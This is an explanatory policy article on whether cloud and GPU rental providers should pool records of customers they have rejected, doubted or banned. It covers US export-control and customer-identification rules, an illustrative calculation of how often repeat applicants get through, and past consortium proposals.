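# Shared databases of flagged customers among cloud compute providers

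## How cloud providers screen customers today

A shared database of flagged customers lets several companies pool records of people and firms they have refused, doubted or removed. Each member adds its own cases and checks the database before accepting a new customer. Banks and insurers have long used such databases to combat fraud. For companies that rent out AI chips, the idea is still a proposal, and there is no known register of the customers they have turned away. Here, a flagged customer is one that a provider has rejected (refused an account), marked suspicious (doubted but not refused) or banned (removed after a finding of abuse). Each provider currently makes these decisions alone and does not share them.

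### Renting GPUs

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are chips that do many calculations at once, and developers use them to train and run AI models. A compute provider, also called a cloud provider, fills data centers with these chips and rents them out over the internet. The customer opens an account, chooses the type and number of chips, and can log in to a machine within minutes. It installs its own software and pays for the hours it uses. This arrangement is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Unlike a chatbot company, which handles every request to its model and can refuse one, an IaaS provider ordinarily does not look at what customers run on its machines.

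The best-known sellers are the large general clouds, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Specialists such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale deal mainly in GPUs. Resellers buy capacity from a provider and sell it to their own customers, so the company that owns the chips may not know who uses them. Customers range from a student who rents one GPU for an afternoon to AI developers with multibillion-dollar contracts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $45 billion compute agreement with Nscale in August 2026 and has since been in talks for another of the same size, according to DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal*.

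Governments care who rents chips mainly because customers can use them from another country. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced chips to China, but a company in Shenzhen can rent the same chips in a Malaysian data center and log in from its office. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, warns that large amounts of rented computing power could train and run AI models that help develop weapons of mass destruction, coordinate cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. Providers also have more everyday worries, above all customers who pay with stolen cards and mine cryptocurrency until the card's owner notices.

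### From signup to termination

Providers told the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a California think tank, that they collect signals at signup, run extra checks on applicants who look risky, monitor the accounts they open, and limit, suspend or terminate the ones that cause trouble.

At signup the applicant typically gives an email address, a phone number and a payment card. The provider's systems also automatically record information such as the applicant's IP address, which gives a rough location, and details of the device and browser. Each signal is weak by itself. A Brazilian card, a Polish phone number and a connection through an anonymizing server could all belong to one honest traveler, but a fraud team would also expect that combination from someone using a stolen card. Software commonly turns the signals into a risk score and compares them with those from accounts the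 provider has closed. This makes it fairly easy for a provider to catch a banned customer who returns with the same card or laptop, but only if that provider issued the ban.

Providers may ask applicants who score badly for an identity document, company registration papers, a description of the planned work or payment in advance. Large clouds also commonly start new accounts with a GPU quota at or near zero, partly because GPUs are scarce and partly to limit fraud. Customers then have to request an increase and may have to explain what it is for.

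A company that wants thousands of GPUs for a year negotiates with sales staff, signs a contract and usually passes a credit check. The provider then knows the company's name and something about its finances, but not necessarily who owns or controls it.

Once an account is open, the provider monitors it mostly from the outside. It can see how hard the chips are working, how much data moves in and out, which internet addresses the machines contact and whether payments clear. Cryptocurrency mining is fairly easy to detect from this data, because miners keep the chips busy around the clock and tend to connect to known mining services. A forbidden customer's model training, however, looks much like a permitted customer's. Providers also get evidence from third parties, such as a bank that reverses a fraudulent payment or a company that complains of attacks from the provider's network.

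A provider can respond at first by capping the number of GPUs a customer can use or blocking certain network traffic while it asks for an explanation. It can also suspend the account, which freezes it but usually leaves the customer's data intact, or terminate it, which closes it. The provider's terms of service reserve these powers, so it seldom needs anyone's permission to use them.

The three kinds of flag arise at different points in this sequence and rest on very different amounts of evidence. A rejection at signup may reflect only a bad risk score on a carelessly completed form, while a ban after an investigation may rest on weeks of logs. Staff within a single company can open the file to see which kind of flag it was.

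### Identity checks and knowing the customer

The debate about cloud customers borrows two terms from banking that people often use interchangeably. A customer identification program (CIP) covers identity checks, which happen mainly when an account is opened. US banks must collect a person's name, date of birth, address and identification number, then verify the person's identity. Know your customer (KYC) is the broader duty to understand who a customer is and what risk it poses, both at signup and afterwards. It includes the identity check and also covers who owns a company, what the company does, and whether its behavior still matches what it said about itself.

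A trading company that registered in Singapore three months ago might ask for 500 GPUs. If its registration and its director's passport are genuine and its bank account works, it will easily pass a CIP. In a KYC review, the provider would also ask why a trading company needs 500 GPUs, who put up the money and whether a larger firm in another country controls it. The recent registration and the large order are red flags, meaning facts about a customer or transaction that call for further checks. A red flag is not proof of wrongdoing, and the review may well clear the company.

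The distinction matters legally because the US government proposed identity checks for cloud customers in 2024 and, in November 2026, imposed a duty to look into their ownership.

### The US rules in December 2026

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US providers of infrastructure as a service, and foreign resellers of their services, to run identification programs for foreign customers. They would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and verify customers' identities. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models with potential for malicious cyber use. One clause covered industry consortia, which is relevant to sharing customer records.

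Commerce appears never to have finalized the proposal. It relied on two executive orders, one from January 2021 on malicious cyber activity and one from October 2023 on AI. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training but left the 2021 order in place. The November 2026 rule did not finalize the proposal either, since it amends the Export Administration Regulations and the 2024 proposal belonged to a separate set of regulations on information technology supply chains. A US cloud company that checks a foreign customer's passport today is therefore following its own policy or some other law, such as sanctions law, and not a federal CIP rule for clouds.

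The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Shipping a chip to a restricted customer could therefore require a license when giving the same customer remote access to it did not. Some overseas purchases were also restricted. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licenses for advanced chips meant for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another listed country, even when the chips were going elsewhere. How far that older requirement applied to rental deals is disputed. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting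 GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as contestable some of the assertions in the bureau's November rule on remote access about the legal status of earlier data center projects.

The bureau filed the new rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later. It is an interim final rule, which means that it binds companies at once while the agency still takes comments, in this case until January 19, 2027. Its stated purpose, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing limits on chip shipments. ("Super Intelligence" is the term that the administration now uses in place of "artificial intelligence", under an executive order.)

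The central provision covers anyone who exports advanced chips, reexports them or transfers them within a foreign country. They need a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies with a headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it when a company has deliberately avoided finding out. The bureau will consider license applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use.

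Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for a significant volume at 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or fewer of the newer models. At an illustrative price of $2.50 per chip per hour, a customer who rented that many all year would pay nearly $17 million. Such customers buy through a sales team rather than signing up with a credit card, so the new duties fall mostly on accounts that providers already examine with some care.

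The count covers a single data center or several "linked" ones, meaning facilities networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. The law firms' accounts are less clear on whether the count combines all of a data center's Chinese-owned customers or treats each one separately. Morrison Foerster names the counting method as a key issue for companies to raise in their comments.

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence on their customers", which includes looking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. This is a KYC duty in the sense used above, because a passport and a registration certificate don't establish who controls a company. Providers also have to keep checking after the first screening. If a data center bought its chips for permitted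 customers and later begins to supply large volumes to a Chinese-owned one, its owner or operator needs a license at that point. Data centers that already served such customers before the rule came out have 90 days from November 19, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue.

The same rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau considers diversion likely. It exempts companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent if the shipper meets certain reporting requirements. An earlier rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, covers chips shipped to China under license. It requires the company that ultimately receives the chips to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access.

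The November license requirement covers chips that go to data centers abroad or change use there, so it appears not to cover a data center in Virginia that rents to the same Chinese-owned customer. The 2024 proposal would have at least required the provider to establish that customer's identity.

### What the next provider learns

Any provider can check an applicant's name against two US government lists. The Treasury Department publishes a list of people and firms with whom Americans may not do business, and the Commerce Department publishes the Entity List of foreign organizations that need a license to receive US technology. Both lists contain only names the government has chosen to publish, and a provider's decision to refuse an applicant does not add that applicant to either list.

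Suppose a provider in Singapore asks an applicant for its ownership papers, traces them to a parent company in Shenzhen that the applicant had denied having, and rejects the application. The provider has done its due diligence, but the applicant can register a new subsidiary and apply to another provider the following week with tidier papers. Under the procedures above, the second provider would not learn what the first one found. A customer could also benefit from this gap without ever being refused. If it rented 500 H100s from each of two unrelated companies, 1,000 in all, each company would see a customer well below the threshold.

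## The argument for sharing refusals

The argument for a shared database begins with that rejected applicant, who approaches another provider a week later with tidier papers. It has four premises:

1. Some refused customers apply elsewhere.
2. The next provider lacks the facts behind the refusal.
3. A shared record would often still match the applicant.
4. A provider that found a match would act on it.

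All four have to hold to a fair degree, since a weakness in any one of them reduces what a database could achieve.

### Customers who move or split their work

The most direct testimony comes from the cloud industry. *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* (Kelly and Saade, 2025) draws on a year of work by a group that the think tank IST convened, mostly people from cloud providers. Microsoft, a large provider, helped pay for the project. One member said, "Adversaries are resorting to a multi-cloud approach." According to the member, this made attackers harder to detect and corner. The member's company could see some malicious activity on a competitor's platform but could not act on it.

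The remark is anonymous and concerns hackers who rent small servers to disguise where their attacks come from. The member described their workloads as very light, whereas training a large AI model takes a great deal of computing. Kelly and Saade also describe hackers who use accounts and abandon them before anyone can investigate, and who rent through layers of resellers rather than directly from the company that owns the machines. These hackers can presumably open new accounts easily.

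For GPUs, the evidence mostly concerns customers whom governments and chip suppliers have turned away. The November 2026 rule is a response to Chinese companies renting abroad the chips they cannot buy. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported that Nvidia's partners faced a "51% non-Chinese quota" and that black-market prices for a rack of its B300 chips had reached $2.8 million. At that price, a buyer who loses one source has good reason to look for another. Still, neither the working group's remark nor the chip market news includes a named customer who opened an account with one provider after another refused them. Providers do not publish their refusals, so outsiders would struggle to find such a case even if there were many.

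A customer can also split its work among providers before any of them refuses it. Banks have long dealt with similar behavior. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers responded by splitting their transactions across accounts and days, a practice called structuring. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, warned that AI developers could split up large computing projects in the same way.

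Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examined how hard it would be to split a training run among providers to stay below a reporting threshold. A provider can fairly easily spot one training run spread across its own data centers, but not one spread across several companies. They note that a new generation of AI models typically needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If a government set the threshold just above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep every piece below it, and few companies can supply a piece that large. Developers also prefer one tightly connected cluster to chips scattered around different data centers. These obstacles are much smaller under the November rule, because many more companies can supply its threshold of about 760 H100s.

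A database of refusals would do little to detect customers who split an order among providers, because a customer that nobody has flagged has no entry. To see the whole order, providers would have to compare lists of their current customers, which would disclose much more. An entry would help only after one provider became suspicious and the others checked their existing accounts against it.

### What the next provider cannot see

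Supporters and critics of stricter screening largely agree that no provider sees enough by itself. In 2023 the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, an industry panel that advises the US president, concluded that no single company could have a comprehensive view of an attacker's activity, though each could see part of it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, opposed the government's plan for identity checks on cloud customers, but acknowledged in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* that a company would find it difficult to detect and respond to malicious customers on its own. The providers in the IST working group thought that sharing information would improve each company's own abuse detection, though they were also looking for an alternative to compulsory identity checks.

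Sharing adds most when the facts exist only in the first provider's files, such as a payment that a bank reversed, an attack that came from the customer's machines, or an applicant's earlier denial that it had a parent company. The next provider could find a parent company in Shenzhen by searching the same corporate registers as the first, if it thought to look, but it could not learn of the denial, because the applicant will not repeat it. Sharing such facts requires the first provider to have recorded them, and Egan and Heim's list of possible duties for providers includes recording each large supply of computing power that they grant or deny.

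### How repeat applications add up

A determined applicant can beat good screening by applying to many providers. Suppose ten providers each independently refuse a bad applicant with probability 0.8. If the applicant tries them all, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.8^10, or about 0.107, so the applicant gets in somewhere 89% of the time.

If the first refusal goes into a shared database, and each later provider refuses a flagged applicant with probability 0.98, the chance of ten refusals becomes 0.8 × 0.98^9, or about 0.667. The applicant then gets in about 33% of the time. Twenty of those 33 percentage points come from the first application, before any record exists, so improving the database could not remove them.

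If half of such applicants return under an identity that does not match the record, that half faces the original odds. The overall figure is then the average of 89% and 33%, or about 61%.

The probabilities are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that providers' decisions are independent. Real providers look at similar signals, so an applicant with convincing papers will tend to pass everywhere and a clumsy one will tend to fail everywhere. In the extreme case, a fifth of bad applicants fool every provider and the rest fool none, so 20% get in with or without a database. In a milder case, each provider refuses half of the bad applicants with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.65, which still averages 0.8. Without sharing, 69% get in. With sharing, the figure is still 33%, so the benefit shrinks from 56 percentage points to 36.

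The calculation also assumes that the applicant goes to one provider at a time and that the first refusal reaches the database before the second application. If someone applied to all ten on the same morning, the providers would find no earlier refusals in the database. The calculation also treats all admissions as equally harmful, although an account closed after two days does less harm than one that runs for a year.

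### New identities

ITIF's main objection to identity checks also applies to shared records. The customers whom governments most want to stop will lie, using stolen payment details, shell companies or verified accounts bought from criminals. According to The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan*, the industry panel argued in 2023 that hackers working for governments would easily get around identity checks, and that the checks might also expand the market in stolen identities. Amazon's security chief co-wrote the panel's report, and Amazon would have had to carry out the checks. But IST, which favors cooperation among providers, told the Commerce Department in 2024 that identity requirements would probably be "a mere inconvenience" to sophisticated state actors.

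Some attackers would never appear in the database, because providers can share only what they have detected. ITIF's example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that used valid accounts and kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years. If an intruder takes over an honest customer's account, checking the database will show only whether that customer has been flagged.

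These critics were objecting to compulsory identity checks at signup, but a record of a refusal could contain more than a name, such as details of a device or payment method that the applicant uses again. New identities also take time and money to create, particularly for large orders, where sales staff would be wary of a shell company with no trading history even if its name had never been flagged. Bryson Bort, the founder of a security startup, told The Record that identity checks add a step but do not solve the problem alone, and the same seems true of a shared database.

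The value of that step depends on who takes it. In the calculation, each additional tenth of applicants who still match the database lowers the share who get in by about 5.6 percentage points, so a database that recognized only one in ten would reduce that share from 89% to about 84%. The applicants who are best at changing identity are probably also the most dangerous, so a database might catch many people with stolen cards but do little to stop an intelligence service. An average such as 61% would not show this difference.

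### Acting on a match

The drop from 89% to 33% also depends on providers refusing almost everyone the database flags. If they refused flagged applicants with probability 0.9 instead of 0.98, 69% would still get in, because an applicant can try nine more times after the first refusal.

Providers have some reasons to be strict. Fraudulent customers cost them money, and GPUs are scarce enough that another customer will usually take the capacity. The November rule adds a legal reason for large accounts. A data center operator that read an entry about the parent company in Shenzhen, and then supplied it above the threshold without a license, would struggle to claim ignorance. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers that keep such customers past the February deadline without a license will "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a business that needs new chips every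 year. The rule gives providers no comparable reason to turn away small accounts.

Providers may also fail to act on a flag. Kelly and Saade describe a tension between careful checks and easy signup, and every extra question risks losing an honest customer. A flag may also be hard to interpret without the file behind it. A sensible provider would treat many entries as grounds for further checks rather than automatic refusal, which would be fairer to wrongly flagged customers, but some bad applicants would pass those checks. Members might also rely on the database and relax their own screening. If the first provider's refusal rate fell from 0.8 to 0.7, the share of bad applicants who got in would rise from 33% to 42%.

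The history of US banks suggests that a duty without penalties would not be enough. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce reporting under the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasive behavior from customers.

### Providers outside the scheme

A shared database affects screening only at the providers that join it. If nine of the ten providers joined and the tenth still refused bad applicants with probability 0.8, the chance of a bad applicant getting in somewhere would rise from 33% to 46%. If five stayed out, it would be 76%. This assumes that the outsiders screen as well as the members do on a first application. Some providers, known as bulletproof hosts, tolerate abuse. If one of them accepted everybody, the chance would be 100% for any customer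 whose needs it could meet.

ITIF warned that law-abiding foreign customers could also choose providers outside the United States to avoid US reporting rules, and the industry panel thought that Chinese cloud companies could benefit substantially. Heim and colleagues, who support oversight of compute providers, accept that rules in one country would push malicious customers and high-risk projects to places with less scrutiny. They suggest that some governments might even welcome the business, much as Ireland used low corporate taxes to attract multinational companies.

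Moving to a provider outside the scheme has drawbacks, however. Hackers rent American servers partly because the traffic then appears to come from within the United States, and they lose that disguise if they move to a host abroad. A customer who wants thousands of advanced GPUs has few providers to choose from, and chip suppliers are also putting pressure on those outside the scheme. CNBC found that sellers of Nvidia chips had told neoclouds, the specialist GPU providers, that they would get no chips if they rented any capacity to Chinese firms, as Stan (2026) recounts in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*.

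Nvidia also requires neoclouds to hand over customer lists that include each customer's capacity needs before it allocates any chips, according to a report in The Information that Faisal (2026) summarizes in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement. A supplier with lists from many neoclouds could notice the same customer at several of them, which no single neocloud can do. But the lists would show only the customers that neoclouds have accepted, so a company that one neocloud had refused might look ordinary on another's list.

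Heim and colleagues discuss a further step for governments, a "club approach" in which countries would get the most advanced chips only if they adopted standards for overseeing compute providers. They caution that it could badly hurt the American chip industry. Control over chips also gives little leverage over a host that rents ordinary servers to hackers. Kelly and Saade propose starting with US providers and later admitting reputable foreign ones, which they think might join voluntarily if the scheme proved useful.

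### Warning the customer

Another objection is that sharing flags alerts customers that they have been detected. Sharing adds little to what applicants know if a provider has already refused or banned them. But a provider may mark a customer as suspicious and keep its account open while it investigates. If a second provider sees the flag and turns the customer away, the customer may guess that its existing account is under suspicion and abandon it before anyone has learned who is behind it. A customer could also apply repeatedly to learn which of its names are in the database.

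Members could avoid warning suspects by holding back entries during an investigation, using entries to prompt extra questions instead of a refusal, or refusing customers without giving reasons. But a delayed entry leaves other providers exposed in the meantime, and an unexplained refusal is hard on an honest applicant. Many hackers abandon their accounts before anyone can investigate, so warning them would do little harm. A warning would do more harm when the customer is a company several months into a large GPU contract, because the company would otherwise have good reason to stay where the provider can watch it.

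## Proposals for cloud providers to share customer records

Since 2021 the US government, its industry advisers and outside researchers have made at least five proposals for cloud providers to share information about customers or abuse. The proposals deal mostly with alerts about attacks, comparisons of current customers and detection software that providers would train together. None describes a register of refused customers, and most do not specify what would protect providers from lawsuits over sharing.

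### Executive Order 13984

President Trump issued Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. It is best known for telling the Commerce Department to draft identity checks for foreign cloud customers. Section 3 of the order gave the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security 120 days to ask the industry how providers could share more information with each other and with government agencies. They had until mid-September 2021 to send the president a report with recommendations.

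The report had to cover voluntary sharing among providers, better ways to identify suspect accounts, and any "liability protections beyond those in existing law" that providers might need. It also had to identify gaps in current law and consider the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that exchange certain technical information about cyberattacks. The order did not specify which customer information providers could exchange. It is unclear whether the two departments delivered the report. Two years after the deadline, the government's industry advisers were still asking for wider protection.

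The same order also required Commerce's rules to limit third parties' access to the identity, payment and IP address records that providers collected, except where the order and other laws allowed it. Other providers count as third parties, so a scheme to share those records with them would have needed an exception.

### Comparing current customers

In their October 2023 paper on KYC for compute providers, Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information for the narrower purpose of catching a developer that splits one large AI project among several of them. They suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the names that appear on both their customer lists without revealing the others.

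A name on both lists would prove little by itself, because many honest companies rent from more than one cloud. The providers would also need to add up what each had sold to that customer. If the customer had used a different subsidiary at each provider, the company names would not match. The providers might still find the link by comparing beneficial owners, whom they would already have to identify under the paper's proposal.

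Membership would be another difficulty. The paper's KYC duties would fall on companies able to supply roughly as much computing as GPT-4's training required, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. A developer that wanted to split its work could turn to smaller companies outside the scheme, so sharing would have to include more companies than the KYC duties cover. Providers would keep records of refused requests only to help investigators and to prove compliance. The paper does not suggest sharing those refusals with other providers.

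Egan and Heim asked Commerce to work with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission on antitrust guidance, and they raised the possibility of legal protection by statute. They were somewhat encouraged by an earlier statement from the two antitrust agencies that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. That statement may not apply to customer records, because information about who buys how much computing is more commercially sensitive than the technical details of an attack.

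### The industry panel's preference for voluntary sharing

In 2023, the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), the industry panel that advises the president, studied how foreign hackers abuse American infrastructure. The president's office had asked for ideas that would keep "a voluntary, private sector-driven operational model". A working draft of NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* concluded that identity checks on foreign customers were unlikely to reduce abuse and could cause friction with US allies. The final report of September 2023 kept that finding.

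The draft also describes existing sharing. Security staff at different companies belong to trust groups, small private circles that exchange evidence about attackers. These groups can act quickly because they are informal, but they depend on personal relationships and are hard to expand. Some members take part in their own time. They may risk their jobs if they share data against company policy, and even warning a victim or another provider can expose them to legal action. A provider may therefore learn that a competitor has banned a customer only if the relevant employees at the two companies know each other.

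NSTAC thought companies could make attacks much more costly by working together to identify "fraudulent accounts across providers and services". This is close to a shared customer record, but none of the panel's six recommendations directly proposes one. The nearest is a working group of providers and agencies, which two existing government cybersecurity centers would run. It would analyze cases of abuse as they happened, using classified material where necessary, and decide what its members could share about each attacker. The panel also proposed a public trial of privacy-protecting technology for joint analysis, and asked the government to work with industry to update the 2015 act, with clearer protection for companies that share and possibly more kinds of information covered.

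Some government officials had suggested a different model to the panel, in which cloud providers would file reports similar to the suspicious activity reports that banks must file with the Treasury Department. The panel was not persuaded, partly because nobody could tell it what behavior would trigger a report. Banks also see the content of transactions, whereas infrastructure providers generally cannot see what their customers are doing. According to people who briefed the panel, banks send information to the government but do not get information back. Under that model, a report would not warn the next provider the customer approached.

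The panel said nobody had shown it rigorous evidence on how common the abuse was. It treated this as a reason for caution about identity checks, but the lack of evidence also makes it hard to judge how much the panel's own voluntary measures would achieve.

### An exemption for providers that cooperate

The consortium idea appeared in a draft regulation in January 2024, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). This was the proposed rule that would have made US providers run a CIP for foreign customers. Section 7.306 offered a way out to providers with a good enough program against abuse, which the draft called an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. The exemption would have worked like this:

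1. The provider sets up a program suited to its size and products. Staff look for red flags and respond to them, for example by watching the account, contacting the customer, refusing or closing the account, or deciding that no response is necessary. The board or a senior manager approves the program.
2. The provider sends the secretary of commerce a written description of the program.
3. The secretary reviews it, asks for more information if necessary, and consults the secretaries of defense and homeland security, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence.
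4. The secretary weighs five factors: whether the program fits the provider's business, how well it deals with red flags, how well the provider oversees its resellers, how far it cooperates with law enforcement, and whether it takes part in collaborative efforts such as a consortium.
5. If the secretary agrees, the provider no longer needs a CIP or the yearly certification that goes with it. It must keep the program up to date, report significant changes and send a notification every year.
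6. The secretary can revoke the exemption at any time.

Members of the consortium would "develop and maintain privacy-preserving data sharing and analytics" to detect malicious cyber activity, and would share tools and expertise with smaller providers. They would have to document how they used the intelligence they received. Joining would count toward an exemption, but would be neither required for one nor enough to guarantee it. Section 7.306 gave members no protection from lawsuits.

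The draft listed alerts from the consortium as a possible source of red flags and refusing a new account as a possible response. A provider could therefore have turned an applicant away because of another member's alert, but the draft did not specify whether an alert could name a customer. A separate clause in the CIP requirements required providers to keep third parties from accessing identity records, with an exception for "threat information" shared with other US providers. That exception would probably have covered a record that a customer had launched an attack, but it might not have covered a note that an applicant had lied about its parent company.

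Each provider would also have had to tell Commerce how it would stop foreign customers who failed identity checks from opening new accounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security apparently meant new accounts with the same provider, since the draft did not require providers to warn each other.

With an exemption, providers would still have had to tell Commerce about foreign customers who trained large AI models with potential for malicious cyber use, normally within 15 days. This was the part of the rule that mattered most for GPU customers. The reports would not have gone to other providers. The rule's enforcement provisions would also still have applied.

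The draft did include a slow way to bar a customer from all US providers. An agency or a provider could refer a foreign person to Commerce, which would investigate whether that person had a pattern of using American clouds for malicious cyber activity. If it found reasonable grounds, it could forbid all US providers to open or keep accounts for that person. A ban would lapse after a year unless Commerce extended it, and providers would have had at least 180 days to comply. Such a ban would have had little effect on hackers who abandon an account within days, though it might have worked against an established company.

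### Industry comments

Commerce had first asked for comments in 2021, before drafting the rule, and received 21 responses. Many commenters supported record-keeping requirements, and many also hoped providers could avoid the compliance costs by following a set of best practices. Some opposed any exemption because they thought it would defeat the purpose of the executive order.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade body whose members are mostly small and medium-sized internet companies, agreed that providers who already reduce risk should be exempt, but complained that the proposed exemption was worth little. It argued that the requirements were so broad and vague that meeting them would probably be more burdensome than running a CIP. One of the red flags was suspicious identity evidence, which a provider can notice only if it collects such evidence, and the exemption was meant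 to remove that burden. Commerce had set no deadline for its decisions and no criteria for revocation, and it offered no right of appeal. The coalition also wanted examples of the collaborative efforts that would count. Without them, providers would have had to pay for a consortium before they knew whether it would help them qualify.

The exemption's appeal depended on the cost of the identity checks it replaced. Commerce estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, while the Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a survey in which banks put a KYC review at $500 to $4,500. A bank's KYC review covers much more than identity, so the two figures are only loosely comparable. But if each identity check actually cost several times Commerce's estimate, large providers with many foreign customers would have had a strong reason to cooperate.

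ITIF objected that Commerce could grant and withdraw exemptions arbitrarily. It instead wanted broad exemptions for companies that take security seriously and extra duties for those that do too little. It also warned that collecting and sharing customers' identity documents would create privacy risks and give hackers a new target. ITIF still urged the United States and like-minded countries to remove the legal barriers that discourage cloud companies from telling governments about malicious activity.

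### The IST consortium plan

IST, which supported the consortium route from the start, made the fullest proposal. In an April 2024 letter, it advised Commerce to require anti-abuse programs by default, with identity checks as the alternative. It also asked Commerce to suspend the CIP deadline while a provider set up its program, publish minimum standards, and let providers correct shortcomings before losing an exemption. These requests addressed several of the industry's complaints.

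In February 2025, Kelly and Saade described how a consortium could work. Microsoft's funding and the cloud companies' role in the working group are reasons to be cautious about the claim that identity checks cost too much for what they achieve. But Microsoft has not opposed customer checks in general. In 2023 it called for know-your-customer checks in advanced AI, which would affect far fewer customers than a customer identification program for every foreign account.

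The plan is about cyber abuse. It covers using AI to detect hackers and does not cover customers who rent chips to train models.

The consortium would first admit US cloud providers of all sizes, then reputable foreign ones, and then prominent cybersecurity firms, which can see attacks that run through hacked routers and other equipment outside the cloud. Nonprofits could join only in the rare cases where they had first-hand knowledge of attackers or could act against them.

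Government agencies would not be standing members of the consortium but would exchange abuse reports and briefings with it. Kelly and Saade feared that the public would take the consortium for a surveillance program, and that courts might treat providers as agents of the government, which would trigger constitutional limits on searches. NSTAC, by contrast, wanted to put its working group inside government centers. Kelly and Saade thought those centers were not doing this work with the wider range of cloud providers.

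A nonprofit trade association would host the consortium, preferably an existing one that could start quickly. The plan has three phases, called crawl, walk and run. In the first, interested providers would sign a charter or cooperative agreement, compare their methods and set up a simple way to exchange risk signals. In the second, they would form groups on law, data standards, engineering and threat intelligence, test technology and choose the host. In the third, they would formally launch the consortium, with regular data sharing and agreed ways of dealing with agencies.

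On this timetable, members would start sending each other tips before they had a host or had worked through the legal questions. But the plan's summary seems to put the choice of host before the first phase, which would be safer.

Under Kelly and Saade's plan, members' staff would at first alert each other to particular threats. Later, members would agree on a common data format and connect their teams in real time. Threat information would go straight to the members who needed it or "into a repository for broader awareness and analysis". This repository is the closest the plan comes to a shared risk database, but Kelly and Saade do not specify whether it would name customers or record refusals at signup. They suggest that after an investigation, a provider could build a behavioral profile of the abusive account and share it so that others could spot similar accounts.

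One recommendation for automated sharing is federated learning, in which each member trains a common detection model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model. The model might learn that a certain combination of payment card, device and login pattern tends to precede abuse, but a provider would not find out from it that another member banned an applicant last week.

The evidence for the method comes from neighboring fields. In a 2020 study by Khramtsova and colleagues, which Kelly and Saade cite, organizations that trained a model together to detect malicious web links improved their detection by 8% to 15% on average. The method may be harder to apply to cloud accounts, because providers record them in different formats and would first have to agree on a common one. A hacker who got into a member's systems might also train the shared model on false data.

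**Terms of service.** The plan addresses customer records most directly in a list of best practices at the end. Several providers in the working group had drafted the list before the study began, and Kelly and Saade edited and endorsed it. It recommends that each provider's terms of service prohibit malicious cyber activity and set out the consequences, "to include sharing of necessary account information with other providers", to prevent and detect similar abuse elsewhere.

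Such a term would help because, as NSTAC noted, many customer contracts restrict disclosure or require the provider to notify customers or get their consent. But the wording covers activity that a provider has found to violate its terms, so it would fit a ban after an investigation better than a suspicion. It might not cover an applicant the provider refused before signing a contract. A company negotiating for thousands of GPUs could also ask the provider to remove the term.

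To protect members, the plan relies on contracts between them, the terms of service and technology that keeps most customer data where it is. It proposes no new law for this purpose.

### Adapting the plan to GPU customers

A consortium for GPU providers would have to share different information. Providers flag hackers largely for their behavior, and a large cloud sees enough bad accounts to train a model on them. They are more likely to flag a large GPU customer because of a fact about its ownership or purpose, such as the undisclosed parent company in Shenzhen. There would be few such cases to learn from, so federated learning would be of little use. Members would have to share the fact itself and the customer's name, through a direct tip or an entry in the repository. Kelly and Saade describe this kind of sharing in the least detail.

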